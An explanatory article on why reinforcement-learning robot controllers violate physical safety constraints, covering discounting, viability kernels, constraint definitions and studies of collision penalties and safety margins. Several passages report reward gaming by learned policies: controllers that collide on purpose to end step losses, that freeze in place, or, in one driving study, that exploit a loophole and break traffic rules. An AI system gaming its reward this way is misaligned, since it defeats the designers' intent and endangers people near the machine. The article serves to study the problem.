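# Reinforcement learning and obstacle avoidance: why learned controllers break physical safety constraints

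## Reinforcement learning, controllers and what a safety constraint is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Engineers use it to produce controllers, the software that reads a machine's sensors and commands its motors many times a second. Such a controller can drive a robot across a warehouse, fly a drone or keep a car in its lane. Because it is trained to collect as much reward as it can, it avoids obstacles only as far as doing so increased its reward during training. A physical safety constraint, by contrast, defines situations that the machine must stay out of, however much reward it could gain by entering them. Research on safe reinforcement learning is largely about getting controllers to meet such constraints.

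### Once round the training loop

In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the DJI RoboMaster S1, a small wheeled robot 32 cm long and 24 cm wide. The robot carries a LiDAR, a sensor that sweeps a laser around and measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. They trained the controllers in a simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

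At each step, the robot receives an observation made up of 1,200 LiDAR distances covering 270°, the direction and distance of the goal, the robot's speed and its previous command. A neural network turns these numbers into an action, made up of a forward speed between −0.5 and 3.0 m/s, a sideways speed of up to 1 m/s (the wheels allow sliding) and a turning rate of up to 2 radians per second. Reverse speed is kept low because the sensor doesn't cover the 90° behind the robot. The rule for choosing an action from an observation is the policy, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The simulator then moves the robot and calculates a reward for the step.

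That reward has five terms. The first rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal, and the second is a small penalty whenever its shortest LiDAR reading drops below a threshold. The third is a bonus for being inside the goal area, and the fourth penalizes abrupt changes of command. The fifth is applied when the attempt ends, and is positive if the robot reached the goal, negative if it collided (the collision penalty) and zero if it ran out of time. Each attempt is called an episode and here lasts at most 512 steps, or 51.2 seconds.

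Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 for this robot, so a collision penalty one second ahead (ten steps) keeps 90% of its weight, and one ten seconds ahead keeps 37%. The value function V(s) is the policy's average return starting from state s. A state in which the robot is close to a wall and moving fast towards it has a low value if the robot usually crashes from there under that policy.

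The controller has to try other actions to find out whether they would have been better, which is called exploration. The network in this robot outputs an average command, and during training the algorithm explores by adding random noise to that command. Jestel and colleagues switch the noise off for evaluation.

A policy-gradient method alternates between running the current policy and updating it. Each update adjusts the network's weights so that actions that earned more than the value function predicted become more probable and actions that earned less become less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in any one update.

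For the RoboMaster, each update used 64 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or about 262,000 steps. Training took 100 million steps in total, which is roughly 380 updates and 116 days of simulated driving.

After training, the policy is a set of network weights, with no explicit rule such as "if the wall is nearer than the stopping distance, brake". Collisions affected those weights only by lowering the return of the actions that came before them, and only in the places where the robot trained. One policy, trained only on open maps with scattered obstacles, collided in 0.5% of test runs on such maps but in 96.7% of runs in mazes, where it drove straight at the goal even when walls were in the way. An explicit rule against contact would have applied in both settings.

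### What a classical planner does instead

A classical motion planner starts from the obstacles' geometry. It takes the space of all positions the robot could occupy, removes every position in which the robot would touch an obstacle, and searches for a path through what remains (LaValle, 2020, *Configuration Space Obstacles*).

Checking a path takes some care, because a path has infinitely many points. Planners commonly test it at small intervals, and if the interval is too large the robot can jump through a thin obstacle between two tests. LaValle's *Checking a Path Segment* (2020) also gives a method that closes the gap. Suppose the clearance, the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle surface, is d. If no point on the robot's body travels further than d during a move, the whole move is free of collisions. For a robot in the plane whose furthest point lies at distance r from its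 centre, a sufficient condition is

|Δx| + |Δy| + r|Δθ| < d

where Δx and Δy are the changes of position and Δθ is the change of heading in radians. The RoboMaster's corners lie 0.2 m from its centre. With 0.5 m of clearance it may drive forward 0.3 m while turning 0.9 radians (about 52°), since 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48.

The guarantee applies to the map, which can be wrong. In *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras*, Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues (2026) ran a planner and a learned policy on the same simulated task, with the same obstacle map as input. A neural network estimated that map from cameras fixed in the room. The planner was A*, a standard shortest-path search. It treated map cells as blocked or free, expanded each obstacle by 0.19 m to leave room for the robot's body, and needed no training. The policy was trained with PPO, with a reward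 of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 10 for a collision.

A* collided in 0.1% of episodes on the true map and in 4.4% to 5.0% on the estimated map, depending on the number of cameras. The learned policy collided in 3.0% to 3.4%. These results show that checking for contact does not by itself make a planner safer, but the confidence intervals overlap, so they don't show that the learned policy is safer either. The planner's advantage is that an engineer can state the conditions it needs to avoid collisions. Steinmetz and colleagues traced nearly all of its failures to errors in the map and to paths that ran too close to obstacles.

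Speed is the other weak point, because a check on positions alone leaves out the robot's momentum. Jestel and colleagues also built a simple classical controller that follows an A* path at a fixed speed. It reached the goal in 96.8% of runs at 1.0 m/s, 61.7% at 1.5 m/s and 24.9% at 2.0 m/s. The planning method was the same throughout, but the robot could no longer stay on its path because the controller did not slow down before tight passages and sharp turns. A learned policy that received directions along the same kind of path succeeded in 98.9% of runs with a top speed of 3.0 m/s, because it slowed down where it had to.

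### Stopping distance and the viability kernel

Roboticists dealt with momentum long before deep learning. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, had their robot consider only those speeds from which it could still stop safely, and then choose the most useful of them. They ran it at up to 95 cm/s among people. A robot that moves at speed v and can brake at b metres per second squared needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Solved for speed, this gives the limit that appears in *Multisensor Data Fusion for Reliable Obstacle Avoidance* (2022), a later use of the same method:

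v ≤ √(2 · d · b)

A robot that drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m to stop. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 0.9 m from the wall, it can no longer brake in time, because the highest speed from which it could stop in that distance is about 1.9 m/s. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it hits the wall 0.68 seconds later at 0.63 m/s, and a contact sensor would register nothing until then.

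Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give the general version. Call the states that must never occur, such as contact with the wall, the failure set. It is not enough to choose, step by step, an action that stays out of the failure set, because at some point no such action may be left. What the controller has to stay inside is the viability kernel:

viability kernel = { states x : some controller, starting from x, avoids the failure set for all time }

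Once a trajectory leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time whatever the controller does. For the robot that can only brake, the kernel contains every combination of clearance d and speed v with d > v²/(2b), where b is the braking deceleration. Safety therefore depends on speed as well as clearance. With 0.9 m of clearance, the robot can stop in time from 1 m/s, which takes 0.25 m, but not from 2 m/s, which takes 1 m.

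The kernel also depends on what the machine can do. If the same robot can turn at 2 radians per second while it brakes, and its wheels don't slip, its centre travels only about 0.71 m towards the wall before it is moving parallel to the wall. If the robot is small enough, a state from which braking alone can't prevent a collision may therefore still be viable.

When outcomes are partly random, the definition has to state how likely avoiding failure must be. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that some policy avoid failure forever with probability 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a probability of 1 − δ over a finite number of steps, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure.

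Real controllers also react late. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, allow for this by assuming the worst: the robot accelerates at its maximum, A, for the whole interval ε until its next decision, and only then brakes. The clearance it needs before it may accelerate is

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If A is also 2 m/s² and there is a decision every 0.1 seconds, the extra term is 0.42 m, so the robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.42 m of clearance instead of 1 m.

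### Four meanings of "respect the constraint"

Safe reinforcement learning usually records unsafe events in a cost signal c, separate from the reward. For example, c might be 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Researchers mean different things when they write that a policy satisfies its constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describe the main definitions.

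The most common is a limit on average cost:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, and d is now the limit. The problem of maximising the return under this condition is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and many algorithms exist for it.

A limit on the probability of any collision counts episodes, and it makes no difference how bad each collision is:

Pr( s_t is unsafe at some step t ) ≤ δ

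A limit on the worst outcomes uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean total cost C in the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ κ

"Never" is a hard constraint, which has to hold at every step with probability 1:

Pr( s_t is safe at every step t ) = 1

In collision avoidance, "safe" often means staying more than a fixed distance from obstacles. Limits on the worst outcomes and limits on every step require separate algorithms.

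An invented example shows how much these conditions differ. Policy A brushes a wall for one step in 50 of 1,000 episodes, while policy B scrapes along a wall for ten steps in 5 of 1,000. Neither calculation discounts later costs.

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.05 | 0.05, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Probability of any collision at most 1% | 5%, fails | 0.5%, passes |
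| Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes at most 2 | 1, passes | 5, fails |
| Never | fails | fails |

Some of these conditions imply others. The probability of any collision cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on that number also caps the probability, which is usually well below the limit. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers use this inequality because the probability is hard to optimise directly. When every limit is zero, all four conditions are equivalent.

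With discounting, a limit on average cost is no longer a limit on the probability of a collision. If a collision ends the episode and has a cost of 1, the average undiscounted cost equals the probability of a collision. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only 0.049, so a policy could crash at that step in one episode out of five and still meet a limit of 0.01.

A guarantee that a robot will never collide always rests on assumptions about the world. Mitsch and colleagues proved, with a theorem prover, that a robot which obeys their clearance rule never hits a stationary obstacle, provided that it starts at rest and its braking power and reaction time stay within the stated bounds. No controller can rule out collisions with moving obstacles, since one may drive into the robot while it stands still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property called passive safety,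 which means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens, given a known top speed for the obstacles. The proof covers every possible run of the model, but it cannot show that the model matches the real robot.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

None of the four conditions specifies when it must hold. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's aim as satisfying the constraints in both training and deployment, but a method can achieve one without the other. The RoboMaster policies could crash in simulation as often as learning required without damaging anything. Crashes can cause damage when a robot learns on real floors, and they are hard to avoid because its early policies are poor and exploration makes it try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping unsafe events rare or absent during this period.

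Wachi and colleagues list which published algorithms have a theoretical guarantee of safety, and whether it covers training, the learned policy or both. Of 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment under a limit on average cost, six have a guarantee for the policy that training settles on. Only one of those six, DOPE, also has a guarantee for training. The other twelve, which include several of the best known, have neither. Of the eight algorithms listed for a fixed limit at every step, seven have both guarantees. Algorithms that learn only from recorded data avoid the problem of safety during training, because the robot does not move while they learn.

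## How a policy learns to steer around an obstacle

The penalty for a collision comes on contact, when it is too late to avoid one. Training therefore has to connect the penalty to actions the robot took several steps earlier, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The usual solution is a value function, which makes it possible to judge an action before its delayed reward arrives (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*).

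### From the crash back to the turn

Imagine a robot that drives at a wall, with a penalty of 10 for contact and no other rewards. The value function starts at zero everywhere. After each step, the algorithm compares the value it predicted with what happened:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This prediction error is positive if the step turned out better than predicted and negative if it turned out worse. During the first crash, δ is zero at every step except the last, where it is −10. If the algorithm corrects the whole error at once, the value of the last state before contact falls to −10 and all other values stay at zero. The penalty then spreads back by one step per crash. On the second crash, the step into the last state before contact has an error of 0 + 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9, so the value of the state before it falls to −9.9. The third crash lowers the value of the state before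 that to −9.8.

Schulman and colleagues' method, which implementations of PPO commonly use, spreads the error over many earlier actions at once. It estimates the advantage A of an action, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state:

A_t = δ_t + (γw)δ_{t+1} + (γw)²δ_{t+2} + …

The factor w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate error, so it is wrong while the value function is still poor. With w = 1, it uses everything that happened afterwards, which makes it noisy because the effects of one action are mixed with those of all the others. Stable-Baselines3, a software library of reinforcement learning algorithms, sets γ to 0.99 and w to 0.95 by default, so the weight shrinks by about 6% per step. After the first crash, the last action before contact has an advantage of −10, the action ten steps earlier −5.4, and the action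 fifty steps earlier −0.5.

Negative advantages make the policy less likely to drive at the wall, but it has to find a better action by exploring. Suppose that after many crashes the value of a state 20 steps from the wall has fallen to −8.2, and that turning aside there lowers the return by 2 because of the extra travel. Sooner or later, random noise in the commands turns the robot aside. The return from that state is then −2 instead of the predicted −8.2, so the turn has an advantage of about +6.2 and the next update makes it more probable.

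Once the robot usually turns, the value of that state rises again to about −2, because the value function averages over what the current policy does. A state right beside a wall can therefore have a high value if the policy reliably drives past the wall, so the value function is not a map of obstacles.

### How far back the penalty reaches

When the values have settled, a certain collision k steps ahead lowers the value of the current state by 10γᵏ. How quickly this fades depends on the discount factor:

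| Steps before contact | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.0003 |

Schulman and colleagues give the rule of thumb that discounting drops effects much further than 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The value of 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

Discounting can change which action is best. Suppose the robot's last chance to turn comes 20 steps before contact, the penalty for turning is again 2, and there is no reward for reaching a goal. With γ = 0.99, the discounted collision penalty at that point is 8.2, so turning is better. With γ = 0.9, it is only 1.2, so the policy with the highest return drives on and hits the wall. The discounted penalty grows as the robot approaches the wall, but by then the robot has left the viability kernel.

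The discount factor applies per step, not per second, so the controller's decision rate also affects how much a future penalty counts. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs one second to stop. If it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, its last chance to brake comes 10 steps before contact, when a penalty of 10 is discounted to 3.5 at γ = 0.9. If it makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, that last chance comes 50 steps before contact, and the penalty is discounted to 0.05. Speeding up a controller without raising γ can therefore weaken its obstacle avoidance.

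### Why the path ends up against the surface

All of this teaches the robot to avoid contact but not to keep a distance, because a penalty for contact alone is zero whether the clearance is 1 mm or 1 m. Other parts of the reward are higher when the clearance is smaller.

When a reward favours reaching the goal quickly and gives nothing for keeping clear of an obstacle, the best path runs along the obstacle's surface. Suppose a round pillar has a radius of 0.5 m, including room for the robot's body, and the start and goal are on opposite sides, each 2 m from its centre. The shortest path that touches the pillar is 4.13 m long, while the shortest path that stays 30 cm away from it is 4.32 m long. At 1 m/s and ten decisions a second, the safer path takes two more steps. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, those steps lower the robot's total reward by 0.1. Discounting has a similar effect even without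 a step penalty, since the reward for reaching the goal arrives later on the longer path.

A path like this avoids collisions as long as conditions exactly match those in training. It leaves no margin for a slightly larger obstacle, a small sensor error or a slight delay in a motor's response.

### A robot arm and two pillars it cannot see

Hao (November 2026) measured the effect in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, had to move its hand to a goal behind two upright pillars. The straight line to the goal always crossed at least one pillar. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm during training and stood in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm either way.

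The policy received the hand's position and velocity and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. It could learn roughly where they stood from the penalties, but not how large they were. Hao trained it with PPO for 150,000 steps and tested it with pillars of up to 55 mm in radius. Each version of the reward had 30 training runs with different random seeds, and each trained policy attempted 50 goals.

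The reward included a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and a cost of 0.05 for every step. One version added a term based on an artificial potential field, an idea that Khatib introduced in 1986 as a way of steering robots directly. In Khatib's method, the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Hao used only the repulsion, as a cost in the reward:

Φ = Σᵢ ( (d_safe − max(dᵢ, 0)) / d_safe )²

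Here dᵢ is the horizontal clearance between the hand and pillar i, and d_safe is 80 mm. The sum includes only pillars closer than d_safe, and only while the hand is below their tops. Hao multiplied Φ by 1.5 and subtracted the result from the reward at each step. This penalty is 0 at a clearance of 80 mm, 0.375 at 40 mm, and 1.5 at the surface.

Policies trained without the potential had an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm from the pillars, compared with 47.9 mm for those trained with it. Hao does not explain why the smaller figure is above zero. Pillar drift and exploration noise may be why, since both cause occasional collisions on a path that touches the surface.

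The two versions did equally well at the training radius, but their results differed with larger pillars. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without a collision. The last column shows the results for a classical potential-field planner, which Hao gave the exact position and size of the pillars.

| Pillar radius | Without potential | With potential | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
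| 30 mm (training) | 92.5 | 94.3 | 90 |
| 35 mm | 69.3 | 94.3 | 90 |
| 40 mm | 32.9 | 94.3 | 90 |
| 45 mm | 22.8 | 94.3 | 90 |
| 50 mm | 17.2 | 93.5 | 90 |
| 55 mm | 9.5 | 89.4 | 90 |

Because the policy does not observe the pillars, the hand follows the same path whatever their size. Without the potential, that path came within 39.6 mm of a pillar's centre on average, so a pillar with a radius of 40 mm reaches it. With the potential, the distance was 77.9 mm, which leaves about 23 mm of clearance even at the largest radius. This policy still does not adapt to larger pillars, but its original clearance happened to exceed the 25 mm by which their radius grew. The planner adapts to keep about 49 mm of clearance at every radius, but its paths were more than twice as long.

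The potential also adds 1.5 to the existing penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, so a larger collision penalty alone might have worked just as well. Hao tested this by training policies without the potential at penalties of 5 and 10, which are 25 and 50 times the original, with ten runs each. The average clearance was 9.9 mm and 17.3 mm, respectively, and safe success at the largest radius was 8.8% and 18.0%. Only one run in ten at the lower penalty and two in ten at the higher one stayed above 50% safe success at that radius, compared with all 30 runs that used the potential. The penalty of 10 did reduce collisions at the training radius, from 6.5% to 1.0%. These results fit the argument that increasing a flat penalty makes contact rarer but does not reliably create a margin.

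Hao trained another 20 runs of each version with the pillars' positions and clearances included in the observation. Without the potential, these policies still collided in 83.1% of attempts at the largest radius, while with it they collided in at most 1.2%. The lack of information about the pillars was therefore not the main cause of the collisions. Hao suggests that this information is of little use when taking a detour reduces the total reward, but did not test this.

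The potential that creates this margin also made paths about 19% longer (0.57 m compared with 0.48 m without it). With the potential, 5.7% of attempts at the training radius ended without reaching the goal, mostly when the goal lay at the far edge of the target area. Doubling the weight of the potential from 1.5 to 3 widened the clearance to 68 mm, but in three of ten runs the policy never learned to reach the goal. Halving the original weight cut the clearance to 25 mm and raised the collision rate at the largest radius to 43%.

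The study covers one simulated task with a fixed layout, and only the hand can collide, not the rest of the arm. The low default penalty also exaggerates the contrast, because the pillars are not solid and a hand moving at full speed passes through one in a step or two, for a penalty of 0.2 to 0.4. Hao therefore cautions that the collision rates describe safety under this particular reward. The tests with larger penalties partly address this concern, but the largest penalty tested was 10, and Hao did not compare the potential with methods that treat safety as a separate constraint.

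### Potential fields as reward

The word "potential" also appears in an older technique with a different purpose. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds the difference between the potentials of two successive states to the reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the first state, which is the same for every path from there. If Φ is low near obstacles, the robot loses reward as it approaches one and regains it as it leaves. The technique can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy has the highest return, so if the best path ran along the surface before, it still does. Hao's potential instead penalizes the robot for being close, and the robot never regains that reward, so the path moves outwards.

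Other recent controllers use related costs. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty covers every link of a robot arm, which Hao's does not. For each link it rises linearly from 0 at a chosen distance τ to 1 at the obstacle's surface:

max(0, 1 − dᵢ/τ)

A reward can also use the field's direction instead of its strength. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the reward term μ(cos σ − 1), where σ is the angle between the arm's motion and a direction calculated from a potential field. The term is zero when the two directions match and −2μ when they are opposite.

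None of these terms depends on how fast the robot is moving. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) therefore combines a clearance penalty with a second one, which it takes from earlier work:

v · max(1 − d, 0)²

Here v is the speed towards the nearest obstacle and d is the clearance in metres. A drone 0.5 m from a wall receives a penalty of 0.5 per step if it flies towards the wall at 2 m/s, 0.25 at 1 m/s and none if it flies parallel to it. This penalty is closer to the physics of stopping, although it only doubles when the speed doubles, while the stopping distance quadruples.

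Enough reward can outweigh any of these penalties. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), the arm incurs a penalty when it comes within 10 cm of an obstacle, equal to the reward for getting 2 cm closer to the goal. A step inside that zone that gains more than 2 cm therefore still earns a net reward. The paper notes that these settings do not impose a hard safety constraint.

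A margin that suits the training environment can also be too wide elsewhere. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, tested drone controllers in 10,240 simulated scenarios with four cylinders, each 0.7 m in radius and at least 1.4 m apart. One controller, based on an earlier method, learned from a smooth penalty for flying close to obstacles. It never collided, always reached its goal and kept at least 0.665 m of clearance in 95% of runs. A version trained with PPO on the same penalty had a corresponding clearance of 0.504 m, collided in 0.18% of runs and reached the goal in 90.5%.

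Tan and colleagues then placed eight cylinders in the scene, with gaps as narrow as 0.5 m. The first controller reached its goal in only 58.3% of runs, and some of its paths cut deep into the cylinders. It usually kept a clearance close to half the narrowest gap in training, but a 0.5 m gap allows at most 0.25 m on both sides.

### A margin from random actions

Some policies keep their distance from obstacles even though the reward has no term for distance. Some algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice of action is, mainly to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that this bonus, combined with a large enough penalty for failure, makes the policy take paths farther from danger.

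The clearest demonstration is a grid in which a robot walks past a cliff. On an open square, all four moves are safe, so the policy's entropy can reach ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Next to the cliff, only three moves are safe, so a policy that avoids falling has an entropy of at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The robot loses some of its entropy bonus there, and a little on squares that lead there, so the most probable path moves away from the edge. A temperature parameter sets the size of the bonus, and higher temperatures give wider detours.

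The same effect appeared with a simulated pendulum, where the reward rose as the pendulum's lean approached 40° and tipping beyond 90° counted as failure. Policies trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances of the motor in tests of 100 episodes each. Higher temperatures also made policies for a one-legged hopping robot more robust, but the gait became slower and some policies kept the robot standing still. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because otherwise the bonus for random actions eventually outweighs it.

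This mechanism did not keep Hao's robot arm well clear of the pillars. When Hao repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that includes an entropy bonus, the arm's average clearance without the potential was just 7.8 mm. This is probably because the collision penalty was only 0.2. With such a small penalty, moves into a pillar remain attractive, so the policy loses hardly any entropy near the surface. SAC also adjusted the size of the bonus automatically in these runs, which may have reduced it as training went on.

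### How a policy comes to ignore an obstacle

A policy can also finish training without learning to avoid an obstacle. This happens when contact carries little penalty, when the robot never experiences contact during training, or when its observations do not show the obstacle.

Tan and colleagues give an example of lightly penalized contact. They trained drone controllers with a fixed-weight penalty for coming close to cylindrical obstacles or entering them. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, their method uses the simulator's equations to calculate directly how each change to the policy affects the result, but it involves the same trade-off between progress and collisions.

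| Weight on the obstacle cost | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.2% | 100% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 19.4% |

At the lowest penalty weight, the drone flew straight through the cylinders, which are not solid in this simulator. In the worst 5% of runs, it passed within 4 cm of a cylinder's axis. The controller had full information about every obstacle's position and size, so poor perception was not the cause. At the highest weight, the drone hardly ever collided but also rarely reached its destination, so choosing the size of the penalty is a separate problem.

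Colliding can also earn a policy more reward than continuing if the collision ends the episode. In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and policies trained without the potential came to collide every time. Hao does not explain this, but in that task the policy loses reward at each step until the hand reaches the goal. A collision stops those losses, so a policy may lose less by taking the single penalty of 0.2 than by continuing.

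A lack of experience affects the policy differently. Each update depends only on the episodes the robot has just run, so a penalty that never occurs in them has no effect on the policy. The RoboMaster controllers trained for 100 million steps, which is at least 195,000 episodes of up to 512 steps. If a certain kind of obstacle appeared in one episode in 10,000, a robot with full-length episodes would meet it about 20 times during training. In those encounters, it would have to crash, then turn aside by chance, often enough to change the network. The RoboMaster policy trained only on open maps is an extreme case, since it had no experience of mazes and collided in almost all of its runs in them.

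When the observation does not reveal an obstacle, the policy learns whichever action has the lower average penalty. Suppose a robot cannot detect an object that blocks its path in one episode out of ten, and that the penalty is 10 for hitting the object and 2 for taking a detour. All ten episodes look the same to the policy, so it has to treat them alike. Driving straight on has an average penalty of 1, compared with 2 for the detour, so the policy learns to drive straight on and the robot hits the object whenever it is there. If the object were there in three episodes out of ten, the average penalty for driving straight on would be 3, and the robot would always take the detour, even when the path was clear. Hao's policies could avoid pillars they never observed only because the pillars stood in nearly the same place each time. Hao points out that the policy would have had no basis for avoiding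 them if the layout had changed between episodes.

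## Setting the collision penalty

The size of the collision penalty relative to the other reward terms determines how much risk a policy will take to save time. If the penalty is too small, the policy with the highest return takes dangerous shortcuts. If it is too large, a robot that still drives badly gets a higher return by never moving.

### A gap that saves six steps

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 for every step it moves and nothing for standing still. It can reach its goal by a safe detour or through a gap between two shelves, which is six steps shorter. The gap saves 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, but the robot hits a shelf there in 2% of attempts. Assume for now that a collision costs the penalty P and nothing else, so that the robot carries on to its goal afterwards, and ignore discounting. The gap gives the higher return as long as

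0.02 × P < 0.6

The policy with the highest return therefore takes the gap unless the penalty exceeds 30. The threshold is the saving divided by the risk, so it rises as the risk falls. At a risk of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.001 = 600. That risk can still matter, because a robot that uses the gap 50 times a day would hit a shelf about once every 20 days.

With a step cost of 0.1, a penalty of 600 makes one collision count as much as 6,000 steps of driving, or ten minutes at ten steps a second. Only the ratio of the penalty to the step cost matters, so if an engineer later doubles the step cost to make the robot hurry, both thresholds double, and a penalty that was large enough may become too small.

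### When standing still wins

The obvious response is to choose a very large penalty. Suppose the robot also earns 100 for reaching its goal, a collision now ends the episode, and the penalty is 600. Early in training the robot crashes in 30% of its attempts. Leaving out the small step costs, the average return for trying is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 600 = −110

Standing still returns 0, which is more than moving returns on average, so training makes movement less and less probable. Once the robot hardly moves, it also stops collecting the experience it needs to drive better. It ends up staying in place, which avoids collisions but means it never reaches its destination.

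The robot has to crash in fewer than 100 / (100 + 600) = 14.3% of attempts before trying pays. For other crash rates, the largest penalty that still makes trying worthwhile is:

| Crash rate | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 30% | 233 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 5% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |

Ending the episode on a collision also lowers the penalty needed to make the gap a bad choice, because a crash now loses the goal reward as well. At a collision risk of 0.1%, the required penalty falls from 600 to 500, and at 2% the gap is a bad choice even without a penalty. But a penalty of 500 still gives the beginner an average return of −80.

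Frozen policies do occur. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several rewards for simulated driving, the simplest of which is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. That reward doesn't encourage the car to move, so the best strategy is often to stay still. Tan and colleagues' drones showed a milder form of this problem, rarely reaching their goal at the highest obstacle weight.

Rules about when to stop are hard to tune for similar reasons. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward that made the car stop too early. When the designers lowered the thresholds, the car could bypass the penalty entirely and learned to break traffic rules.

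### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined where published rewards fell on this trade-off. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three imaginary drives: a successful one, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

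Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. Seven of the nine reward functions, however, gave the drive a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

In most of these rewards, the terms for progress or speed outweighed the collision penalty. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave about 1 point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimated that a successful drive of 1 km returned 1,003 points, a crash halfway 501 and staying parked 0. Another reward, from Liang and colleagues in 2018, subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle but added the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h made up the penalty in less than 0.2 seconds.

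For the two rewards that passed this test, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. This is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two came from Isele and colleagues, who in 2018 trained a car to cross intersections. It gave 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A successful turn takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit returns −1. The equation becomes

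−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful turns for each crash. A turn is only about 20 m long, so the car needs to drive just 0.11 km per collision to do as well as a parked one.

The stricter of the two rewards had a penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed, and its indifference point was 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score as well as a parked car. To require driving as safely as those drivers, Isele and colleagues' penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 instead of 10.

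These figures rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but the gap is too wide for reasonable changes to the assumptions to close. An indifference point measures how often a car can crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash, since a policy that can drive more safely still gets a higher reward for doing so.

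The way researchers chose these rewards may explain the pattern. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed theirs, and all eight had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. They would not have kept a penalty so large that the car learned to stay still.

### Raising the weight over time

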